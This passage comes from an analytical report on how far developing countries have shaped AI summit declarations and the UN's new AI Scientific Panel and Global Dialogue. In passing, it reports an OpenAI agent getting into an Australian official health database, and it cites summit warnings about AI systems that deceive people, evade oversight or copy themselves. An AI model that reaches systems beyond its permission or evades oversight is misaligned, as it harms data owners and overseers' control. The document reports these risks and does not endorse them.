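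Countries also disagree about how far AI rules should be common to all. Türkiye wanted one legal framework for everybody. S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and strategies. A common framework can require less if countries decide more for themselves, but India does not reject common standards. George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, had told the Security Council for India that AI needs governance and standards that address risks.

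India also expects to supply AI to other developing countries, and Jaishankar promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. Bangladesh, as a buyer, wants low prices and technology transfer. An Indian company that has spent heavily on a model may not want to offer either, so the two governments could be on opposite sides of a negotiation about access.

These differences affect any later measurement of influence. The Congolese demand for a fund is easy to check, because the fund will either exist or not. A "stake" in the rules is so vague that almost any outcome could count as success or failure. Argentina's position creates a different problem. Suppose that a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict an agreement is, Argentina wants 0, the first draft is at 4, and the talks collapse and leave no rules at all. The preference attainment method gives Argentina:

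|0 − 4| − |0 − 0| = 4

Argentina would get the highest possible score under that draft without having done anything. The United States also opposes global governance of AI and would be a more likely cause of the collapse.

### Do safety and development compete?

Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry is that a few countries and companies will set the pace while restrictions hold everyone else back, which would widen existing gaps and could turn a safety agenda into a strategy of "technological exclusion". Nigeria's argument implies a further harm, since a clinic that gets a useful diagnostic tool five years late loses out even if nobody intended to exclude it.

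The fear has some basis. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off its strongest models. The order determined what people in other countries could use, though it was not aimed at poor countries.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of rule. Limits on releasing or exporting models affect users everywhere, including those in Lagos or Dhaka. Limits on training more powerful models would first affect American and Chinese companies, and could give others time to catch up. The exception is a limit that lets the leaders keep their existing models but stops newcomers from building equally powerful ones. India, which wants its own models, would lose more from such a limit than Bangladesh, which mainly wants affordable access.

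The reply to Dar's objection is that countries with weak institutions have the most to lose when AI systems fail. Nkosi's warning about a world without guardrails comes close to this argument, and Dar accepted part of it by saying that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If so, a government cannot protect its people merely by not developing frontier AI itself.

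Weak institutions could make the damage worse. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Australian prime minister revealed on the day of the Council meeting that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. A health ministry with no security team might never discover a similar breach. Where AI arrives through vendor contracts and software updates, as UNDP found in small states, officials might not know which systems to check. If somebody used AI to develop a biological weapon, countries with few hospitals would be among the least able to cope with the outbreak.

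This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. The best-known incidents of 2026 hit an American platform and an Australian database, and a country that keeps its health records on paper has less for a runaway agent to break into. But that protection disappears as governments put more services online, as those asking for access want to do. If they get the technology, they will need more protection from failures than they do now.

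Some safety measures would not restrict developing countries' access to technology. Bengio and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both called for shared systems for reporting AI incidents, and Altman also wanted secure channels for governments to exchange information about new vulnerabilities. A developing country that joined might learn about a flaw in software that its hospitals use. But it would have to be admitted, and the United States and China have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents between themselves.

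## Did wider attendance at the AI summits change what was agreed?

Wider attendance probably changed the wording of the AI summit texts only slightly. Their main subject moved from catastrophic risk at Bletchley Park to access and economic benefit in New Delhi, but this change followed the host's priorities more closely than the number of developing countries taking part. Large powers that dislike binding rules probably also helped keep the New Delhi text weak. The best evidence that developing countries changed a text comes from Seoul, where the changes were modest.

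### From severe risk to access

The table compares what governments agreed at the four summits. The Seoul column covers the ministers' statement, because no developing country joined the leaders' declaration.

| Point | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier AI | Chemical and biological weapons, systems that evade human oversight | None | None, only "potential security aspects" |
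| Testing frontier AI | Developers to test, governments to build their own ability | Outside evaluations, shared test data, a plan to define severe risk | None | Shared tools and benchmarks for AI in general |
| Computing power | None | "AI-related resources" for small firms and researchers | Part of a new public-interest AI initiative | Affordable "AI resources" for all countries |
| Capacity building | Support for policies that help developing countries | Joint research and training, including with developing countries | Urgent need to assist developing countries | Skills and training for everyone |
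| Development | UN development goals | UN development goals, a larger part for developing countries in discussions | Smaller digital divides | Growth and social good through wider use of AI |
| Money promised | None | None | None | None |
| Follow-up | Another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on severe risk before Paris | A list of events in other forums | "Continued cooperation", with no date |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as moving from existential risk to "the real-world impact of AI", but attention to severe risk rose after Bletchley and peaked in Seoul. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of catastrophe in general terms. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were more specific, describing AI that could help non-state groups build chemical or biological weapons, and systems that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission.

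Most of this was missing from the Paris statement nine months later (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Governments praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They did not mention thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by then. The drafters had mostly left AI risks out before the leaders arrived. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, describes a draft of 30 January that barely mentioned them.

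The New Delhi text does not contain the terms "risk", "frontier", "human rights", "capacity building" or "developing countries". The Paris statement contains all of them except "frontier", though it is no longer than the New Delhi text.

These gaps are surprising, since India presented the summit as a turn towards the Global South. Word searches can miss relevant passages, because "all countries" includes poor ones and training public officials is a form of capacity building. But the wording matters to a government that wants help. In Paris, signatories stressed the urgency of assisting developing countries, while in New Delhi they recognised the importance of affordable access for everyone, without indicating who should provide it or pay for it.

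### How India prepared the declaration

European Union papers give the clearest view of the timetable:

- **15 January 2026:** EU governments learn that the European Commission wants to join discussions on a declaration, according to the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026).
- **10 February:** The Council of the EU sends them a "revised" text.
- **13 February:** The Council of the EU circulates the same text for the Commission to endorse.
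- **16 February:** The summit opens.
- **21 February:** India publishes the declaration.

The final text differs from the 10 February draft only in small corrections, such as changing "complimentarily" to "complementarity". The wording was therefore settled at least six days before the summit opened, and ministers' statements in New Delhi did not change it.

The declaration came out a day later than expected. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. The declaration then had just over 70 signatories. By the next day, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed (Daily Sabah, 2026), and the text had not changed.

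India's government most likely wrote the first draft, since Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the declaration as "propounded by India". It is much harder to establish what other governments asked for. A "revised" text implies an earlier one, but neither an earlier draft nor other governments' comments seem to be public, and without them it is impossible to trace how negotiations changed the text.

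Other countries could influence the summit mainly through its seven working groups, one for each theme. India chaired every group alongside international co-chairs, according to a report by the Carnegie Endowment. Nalwoga notes that Rwanda, for example, co-chaired the group on human capital. A co-chair can see proposals early and help decide which go forward. But another government would have struggled to get a proposal adopted if India, as chair, opposed it.

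The Indian government's Press Information Bureau said before the summit that over 100 countries had "engaged" through the groups. "Engaged" could mean anything from writing a chapter to joining one video call. The declaration's current list has 90 countries, so some governments apparently took part in the preparations but did not endorse the result.

The preparations for Paris were slower. Over seven months, the governance working group discussed how to make national standards and policies work together. Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs, called the discussions "important" but "inconclusive". The group also compiled a review of existing AI initiatives, but its rapporteurs chose not to publish it because they could not verify what each organisation had reported about itself.

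### What the seven themes commit anyone to

Each theme in the AI Impact Summit declaration has at least one initiative. The last column shows what governments did about each initiative by endorsing the declaration.

| Theme | Initiative | What signatories did |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI | Took note |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for others to copy | Took note |
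| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognised its development |
| Science | A network of research institutions | Took note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Took note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook | Took note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognised the principles as a guide, took note of the playbook |

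The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. None of the themes has a deadline, a budget or a responsible government. The declaration comes closest to a commitment on energy efficiency, where signatories recognised that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us". A ministry in Gambia that needs computing time cannot claim any under the charter, and the declaration does not mention computing power by name.

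Separately, AI companies in New Delhi voluntarily promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Better testing could help countries where models work badly in local languages, but neither promise deals with severe risk. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI dangers, complains that delegates discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with great urgency in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The same article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all.

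### The money and the delivery

None of the four declarations promises a sum of money, though funds and investments were announced alongside the last two. In Paris, backers put $400 million into Current AI, an initiative for public-interest AI, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*.

The amounts in New Delhi were far larger, but most of the money was for business in India. Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology there within two years. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance's share covers seven years and Adani's runs to 2035, so their pledges alone cannot account for the minister's two-year figure. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. At the summit, the UN Secretary-General called for a fund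 of $3 billion, about 1.5% of what Vaishnaw expected for India alone, to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power.

Some of the promised outputs were available online by May 2026, namely the charter, the framework for the shared library and the playbooks, but that doesn't show whether anybody uses them. In April, Hickok and colleagues described several of the summit's initiatives as still in the early stages and noted that the declaration has no mechanism for tracking them. Two months is too short to judge a library of testing tools, but without a duty to report, even a serious delay could go unnoticed. The companies' promises are slightly easier to follow, because India wants the companies to report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's voluntary framework for AI developers.

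### Pressure from developing countries

The summit texts do not fit well with the idea that developing countries pushed the summits away from severe risk as more of them took part. The Seoul ministers' statement covers severe risk in more detail than the Bletchley text, and slightly fewer developing countries endorsed it. But the Paris statement dropped the subject even though developing countries' share of signatories fell. In New Delhi their share was the highest so far, yet the text no longer used the phrase "developing countries".

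Seoul is a better test, because two groups agreed texts there a day apart under the same hosts. No developing country joined the leaders' declaration or its annex, and neither contains the words "developing countries". The ministers' statement uses the phrase twice, in passages on joint research and on taking part in international discussions. The ministers also recognised that safety tests should consider "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe", while the leaders mentioned such diversity only as a general aim of AI policy.

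The nine developing countries may not be responsible for these lines. The ministers' statement is longer, which left room for more subjects, and British or South Korean officials could have added the lines for the audience they expected. Still, the lines are roughly what we would expect to see if attendance brought influence. They also did not displace safety, since the same statement has the most detailed passage on severe risk in the series.

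The Paris statement contains smaller signs that wider attendance may have affected the text. In it, governments cited the African Union's AI strategy and looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a forum in Thailand and the World AI Conference in China. Rwanda, Thailand, China and the African Union Commission all signed, so each may have asked for its own event or document to be included, but France could equally have added them as a courtesy. The New Delhi declaration names no event or strategy from any developing country other than India.

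The New Delhi declaration also contains little of what developing countries had been requesting elsewhere. Nepal, for example, asked the UN for more technology transfer in 2025, and a few months later it endorsed the declaration, which does not mention it. Nepal would still be credited with some influence under preference attainment, which compares what a country wanted with what was agreed, because the declaration's opening theme is access to AI, but that match could be luck.

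### The choice of host

The changes fit the hosts' priorities better than they fit wider attendance. Britain called the first summit to discuss safety and co-chaired the second, in Seoul. Severe risk appears in the texts of those two summits but not in those of the later two. France wanted a summit about action, public-interest AI and work, and its statement covers all three. India's declaration follows the seven themes of its own programme.

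Hosts also have the means to get what they want, because they choose the guests, chair the preparations and usually decide when a text is final. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues observed that the early meetings had benefited from hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, and that later hosts might have less of it.

India had interests that other developing countries did not necessarily share. A month before the summit, Lele and Pradhan (2026) urged "domestically viable outcomes aligned with India's strategic interests" in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* and recommended voluntary mechanisms. Both write for an Indian research institute, so this was advice to the government and not its official position. But the outcome closely resembled their advice, since India got a voluntary text and a great deal of investment. Countries that expect to buy AI from India,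 such as Bangladesh, got no promise about prices.

*The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a larger role, describing every summit as a "complex tussle" between the host's aims and those of the AI industry. Companies were certainly prominent in New Delhi. Prime Minister Modi posed for photographs with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many firms announced deals with Indian partners.

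Even if the choice of host explains what changed, one developing country, India, had real influence. A summit in London in February 2026 is unlikely to have produced a declaration with seven Indian themes. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, so it helped lead both of the meetings that turned away from severe risk. But this influence came from hosting, and most developing countries lack the money and diplomatic weight to bring 90 governments to their capital.

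Four summits are a small sample, and the mood in AI policy changed over the same years as the hosts did. A different host in 2025 might also have wanted to talk about investment.

### What the large powers wanted

The United States refused to sign in Paris, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. It then endorsed the New Delhi text, though its position on global rules had not softened. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding, and the New Delhi declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, meets that condition.

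American pressure does not explain the Paris statement well. The leaked draft that barely mentioned risk dates from ten days after President Trump took office, and the governance working group had started months earlier. If American pressure had succeeded in shaping the text, the United States would presumably have signed it.

It explains more about what changed between Paris and New Delhi. The Paris statement mentions human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN's plans for a Global Dialogue and a Scientific Panel. None of these is in the New Delhi declaration. The omission of the UN plans, at least, is consistent with the views of the Trump administration, which has criticised multilateral organisations and left several of them. Other omissions may have suited China or Iran, which also endorsed the text. China can hardly have argued for them at the summit itself, because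 it was "all but absent" from the event, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026).

The United States did not need to demand any of this, because an Indian official who wanted both the United States and China to sign could have guessed what to leave out. India also had other reasons to please the United States. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, and signed a separate declaration on AI with the United States.

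Large powers may have more to bargain with. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that so few countries build frontier AI that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". His claim is more convincing for rules on frontier models, which would achieve little without the countries that host the developers, but it goes too far for agreements on access, where the buyers' views matter commercially.

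India's choices as host thus explain which subjects the New Delhi declaration covers. The wish to include the United States and China is the most likely reason it contains so few obligations. The two explanations overlap, and only the missing drafts could show how much each contributed.

### Did presence become decision-making power?

India's government claims to have made the summit inclusive, and outside opinion is divided on whether it succeeded. The most favourable assessment is a May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva. Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish wrote the brief, which gives their own views, not the South Centre's. They credit India with placing the concerns of the Global South "at the core" of the discussions, and they want UN bodies to develop the declaration's priorities further. The brief relies mainly on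 the summit's documents and on Indian government attendance figures, which are reasonable evidence about the agenda but not about who made the decisions.

Attendance figures are a poor guide to influence over what was agreed, because India opened the venue to the public and attending the exhibition gave visitors no say over the declaration. Brookings put the number of visitors at 300,000, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley.

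Research ICT Africa, whose staff took part in events in New Delhi, calls the declaration's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin", based on a reading of the text and a comparison with earlier summits. The summits in Britain and South Korea, for instance, had produced plans for AI safety institutes, and the Paris summit had led to a coalition on AI's environmental effects. The criticism is easy to confirm from the text, but it concerns how much governments agreed, and a weak agreement can still reflect every participant's wishes.

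Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, uses counts of leaders, ministers and signatures. Few senior African officials attended, and only 11 African countries had endorsed the declaration when Nalwoga wrote. Nalwoga concludes that either India consulted Africans too little or the agenda did not match their priorities. The low count could also mean that many governments saw little to gain from signing. The current list has 12 African countries, including Seychelles. That is under a quarter of the continent's countries, but more than the seven that signed in Paris and the three at Bletchley.

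Hickok and colleagues, who helped to run a meeting of more than 400 experts in New Delhi, argue from experience that India alone set the terms for civil society. Alanoca and Okolo agree, based on what they observed and on remarks by panellists. One panellist, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, noted that the dates clashed with both the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel was in the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

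This is good evidence about how the organisers treated campaigners and academics, but much weaker evidence about governments, which had working groups and diplomatic channels that campaigners did not. The dates may have affected both groups, since officials from countries that observe Ramadan had the same reason to stay at home.

Supporters and critics are partly describing different things. India moved subjects that matter to developing countries to the top of the agenda. But neither side has traced a proposal from another developing country into the final text, so the claim that those countries gained decision-making power remains unproven.

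### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host that summit and then host the 2028 one, but Hickok and colleagues found no confirmation of this by April 2026. If this happens, three high-income countries will have led or co-led the summits in Paris, Geneva and the Emirates, and India will be the only developing country to have led or co-led a summit.

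No standing rule obliges Switzerland to keep India's themes, working groups or guest list. In the spring of 2026, commentators were still urging the Swiss to widen participation and open up the agenda, which suggests that neither was settled. Narayanan and Danish want organisers to set aside money and technical help for developing countries, and to review what earlier summits achieved. Alanoca and Okolo ask for support with visas and costs, because Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world. But many poorer governments already have diplomats there, who would need neither a flight nor a visa, though small missions may have nobody to spare.

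The timetable matters more than the venue for drafting. In New Delhi, the text was settled only 26 days after the Commission notified EU governments. A small ministry would need longer than that to consult other departments and propose a change. Switzerland could help by circulating an early draft and publishing the comments on it, which would also let outsiders see who had influenced which parts of the text.

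The Geneva summit will also help distinguish the three explanations. Switzerland is rich, but it was not among the ten countries in the closed session at Bletchley or the leaders' session in Seoul. If hosts decide the subjects, access for developing countries will probably become a lower priority unless the Swiss happen to favour it. If large powers set the limits, any firm obligation will probably be removed before the final draft, or the United States will again refuse to sign. If developing countries now have influence of their own, the text will probably mention them again and assign somebody to help them.

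## How much influence do developing countries have in the United Nations process?

Developing countries have had more influence at the United Nations than at the AI summits, mainly over the resolution that created the UN's two AI bodies. In June 2025 their main bloc refused to support a draft of it, and the next draft had much more on skills and computing power for developing countries. They failed to get government control of the Scientific Panel, and the fund they want for building AI capacity is still only a proposal.

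### How the process works

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that included creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Governments spent most of 2025 negotiating how the two would work. On 26 August the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution applies only to non-military AI.

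The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. For each session, the president of the General Assembly appoints one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models.

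The Scientific Panel publishes one main report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and presents it at the Dialogue. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

The Secretary-General chose the Panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly then appointed them for three years. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. No more than two members may have the same nationality, which limits the United States and China to four seats between them.

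Nearly half of the panel's members come from developing regions, according to the UN Foundation. That is less than developing countries' two-thirds share of UN membership, but far more than their share of the network of AI safety institutes, where Kenya is the only developing country. However, panel members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

The United States objected to the Panel as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate" and asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The UN's account of the meeting gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions:

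193 − (117 + 2 + 2) = 72 UN members that did not vote

Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, although it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration that month. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated.

### What the G77 asked for in 2025

The Group of 77 (G77) negotiates for developing countries at the UN. It now has 134 members, including a few rich ones such as Qatar, and usually speaks together with China. In 2025, Iraq delivered its statements and Kenya led its negotiating team. Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks and issued the drafts.

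The table compares the requests in the G77's 2025 statements with the final resolution. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), from 14 March, is the most detailed of these statements.

| What the G77 wanted | What the resolution contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong provisions on capacity building | Computing and skills in developing countries as a topic, tailored help from UN agencies | Met, without new money |
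| Regional balance on the Panel | "Balanced geographic representation", one co-chair from a developing country | Met |
| No selection committee | The Secretary-General proposes members and the Assembly appoints them | Met |
| Openness about funding | Donors' contributions made public | Met |
| A role for governments in nominations | "Due consideration" to their nominees | Partly met |
| No high-level review of either body | The Assembly "may" decide on their future during a wider review | Partly met |
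| Policy recommendations from the Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary each year, "common understandings" after the second session | Partly met |
| A plenary of governments over the Panel, with an elected bureau | Up to two discussions a year between the Assembly and the Panel's co-chairs | Dropped |
| Power for the Panel to commission studies | Existing research only | Dropped |
| Fellowships or training through the Panel | None | Dropped |
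| A separate government track in the Dialogue | One plenary for everyone, with a segment for governments | Dropped |
| A fixed location | Geneva and New York in turn | Dropped |

The G77 got four of its 12 requests, part of three more, and none of the other five. In its statement on the day of adoption, the bloc put capacity building "first and foremost" among its priorities, so judged by those priorities, it did better than the count suggests. But it made the statement after the bargaining was over, when it had a reason to stress what it had won.

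### How the text changed

The UN drafts make it possible to trace a demand through the negotiations, which cannot be done for the New Delhi Declaration. In the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June, the Dialogue's topic on capacity was only "capacity gaps". Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that by 17 June the G77 and China had said they could not support that draft. The 24 June draft expanded the topic to cover access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. It also added open-source models as a topic and a new paragraph on capacity building by UN agencies.

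This is strong evidence of influence. One draft lacked the wording, the countries that wanted more made a dated objection, and a new draft a week later included more of what they wanted. But the evidence doesn't include confirmation from a negotiator in another bloc that the objection caused the change. *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025) quotes several Kenyan officials on Kenya's importance to the deal, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

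China may deserve part of the credit, because it had sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building in 2024 and was a powerful ally for the G77 on this point. Rich countries could also accept the new wording at little cost, because UN agencies were to do the work "within their respective mandates and resources".

Two smaller changes fit the same pattern. In March the G77 asked for "full transparency" about funding, a phrase that was absent from the 4 June draft but appeared in the 24 June draft. Governments' nominations for the Panel were another of the bloc's stated priorities. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July did not mention them, but the final resolution did.

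The G77 came close to getting its plenary of governments. A draft of 15 May proposed a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would have met twice a year and elected half of the 20-member committee that would appoint the Panel, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Both bodies were gone by 4 June. According to the UN's record of the adoption, the European Union's speaker told the Assembly that the EU had consistently pressed for a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to companies and campaigners. On structure, the final text is much closer to the EU's position than to the G77's.

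Losing the plenary may not have hurt small states much. A plenary would have given each of them a vote, but it would also have been another body to attend, and large powers could have used it to bargain over the science. The ban on commissioning studies seems to hurt them more. Only about 2% of AI research comes from Africa, according to the UN Foundation, so a Panel that can only summarise existing work will have little to say about topics such as how AI systems fail in African hospitals.

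The wording on what the Dialogue would eventually produce changed with nearly every draft:

- **15 May:** a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt
- **4 June:** a chapter on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact
- **24 June:** a separate resolution on AI governance
- **17 July:** a negotiated declaration to feed into the review
- **26 August (final):** consultations "to agree on common understandings" to feed into the review

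The G77 wanted "a clear outcome", but the last version is vaguer than most earlier ones. It isn't clear who weakened it. The United States is an obvious candidate because it opposes global rules on AI. But Global Partners Digital, which campaigns on human rights, also argued against outcomes that only states negotiate.

### The first session, July 2026

The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, came from El Salvador and Estonia. Aneja and Gupta see the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. Consultations began in January 2026, six months before the session, and covered themes and regions.

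In consultations on the programme in April, the G77 approved the main themes but asked for more on financing, jobs, and the energy and water that data centres use, according to a G77 statement delivered by Uruguay. It also asked whether there would be interpreters and what had happened to the travel support that the resolution encourages. Because many of its delegations are small, it thanked the co-chairs for avoiding simultaneous sessions and asked them to continue, but the July programme still had overlapping sessions.

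Published attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The country figures are compatible, but the participant totals are not, possibly because one counts people who registered and the other counts people who came.

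The difference matters because the Dialogue's main claim is that it is universal. A turnout of 163 countries is about 84% of UN members, while just over 100 is little more than half, and not far above the 97 countries that have endorsed an AI summit declaration. If 163 is right, more than 60 countries that have never endorsed a summit declaration sent a delegation to Geneva. Neither figure shows how many countries spoke, and a single diplomat from a local mission counts as a delegation.

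### What a co-chairs' summary is worth

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
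- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

The first two are close to what the G77 has been asking for since January 2025. None of the four deals specifically with frontier AI, and the call for investment does not say who should pay.

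The co-chairs wrote the summary in their own names, without negotiating the text or needing any government's approval. This helps small states in some ways. A mission with four diplomats doesn't have to spend nights bargaining over wording, and a large power cannot strike out a paragraph on computing power.

The drawback is that governments have not agreed to the wording of a co-chairs' summary. UN negotiators greatly value "agreed language", which is wording that governments have already accepted and find awkward to reject later. In a separate UN review of the information society, for example, the G77 complained in a statement that a draft had left out a passage "despite this being agreed language". Wording from a co-chairs' summary lacks that status, so if the United States objects to "sustained investment" in a future text, El Salvador cannot reply that the United States accepted the phrase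 in Geneva.

### A fund for AI capacity

The proposal for a fund has been under discussion at the UN for more than two years. In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund for AI and a network of centres to develop skills. Instead of creating the fund in that month's Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea into account, according to the UN's *Objective 5.9* page.

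Secretary-General António Guterres delivered that report in July 2025. Its aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In a later speech published by the UN, Guterres told governments that the options included philanthropic money, cheap loans, computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships, and promised to begin consultations on a fund.

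The $3 billion that Guterres called for in New Delhi in February 2026 was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to the UN's text of the speech. Shared equally among the 129 UN members that are developing countries, it would come to:

$3 billion ÷ 129 = about $23 million each

That is roughly twice the budget of an average AI safety institute. It could pay for training and some computing time, but it would not be enough for a country to build a frontier model.

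Two months later the G77 noticed that the fund was missing from the plans for the Dialogue. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that Guterres still promised to present recommendations "soon". In September 2026 the Congolese prime minister still spoke of a proposed fund. The $3 billion remains a target, and public accounts of the fund do not name any donors or pledges.

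The network has made more progress. The Eastleigh Voice reports that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it. Nominating a centre is much easier than starting a fund, because a government can choose an institute it already pays for. But a nomination doesn't guarantee that a researcher in Malawi will get any computing time at the centre.

Money is scarce across the whole process. The secretariat must work within the UN's existing resources, and Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) expected it to depend on voluntary funding, including from technology companies, and described American cuts to UN funding as an obstacle to the global fund. Development banks may be a more promising source. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February 2026, and according to UNDP (2026), they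 were working in October to move it "from launch to delivery". The initiative is separate from the proposed UN fund, and the Dialogue has no authority over it.

### Equal seats and the lowest common denominator

De Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that including every country is the Dialogue's greatest strength, because it provides legitimacy, and also its greatest difficulty, because it makes it hard to agree on more than what every country already accepts. The four areas of convergence support this, since few governments would oppose protecting children or closing gaps in skills.

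The leading AI powers can also ignore what other countries agree on. The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, but a month later, at the launch of the Dialogue, Michael Kratsios of the White House rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No other country there pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. American companies provide most of the AI that people use, with about 93% of visits to the main language model platforms in August 2025, according to a RAND analysis cited in Lean (2026), *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*.

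China has taken the opposite position and warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Its support gives the G77 more weight and gains China allies at the UN. But China gives up very little by supporting a forum with no enforcement power, so its support is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own developers.

Defenders of the process reply that legitimacy can matter even without enforcement. Chatham House calls the new bodies "mostly powerless" but argues that they could produce influential but non-binding norms. Governments could then write these norms into national law. If 100 of them adopted the same rule on protecting children from chatbots, American companies would have to follow it in those markets, whatever the US government thought of the Dialogue. The argument is much weaker for frontier AI, because a developing country's laws cannot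 stop a company from training a model in the United States.

The vote on the Panel showed that a majority can go ahead over American objections, and developing countries have enough votes to do this again on other texts. But they cannot force others to provide computing power or money by voting for it, which is why the fund has stalled while the Panel is at work.

### What the New York session is meant to produce

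The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have a harder task than López and Tammsaar did, because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Governments have not previously been asked to agree on anything as part of the Dialogue. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, chooses the co-chairs, and one of the two must again come from a developing country.

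The common understandings will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 2027–28 session. Governments may also decide then whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. This gives the G77 a reason to settle for modest wording in May, since a public failure would make both bodies easier to close.

De Mooij expects the months before the session to determine whether broad participation leads to agreement, and names child protection as one of the themes that stood out in Geneva. Agreement on financing will be much harder to reach. The resolution does not require the understandings to cover money, testing or frontier AI, so a one-page text on children's safety and digital skills would meet its requirements.

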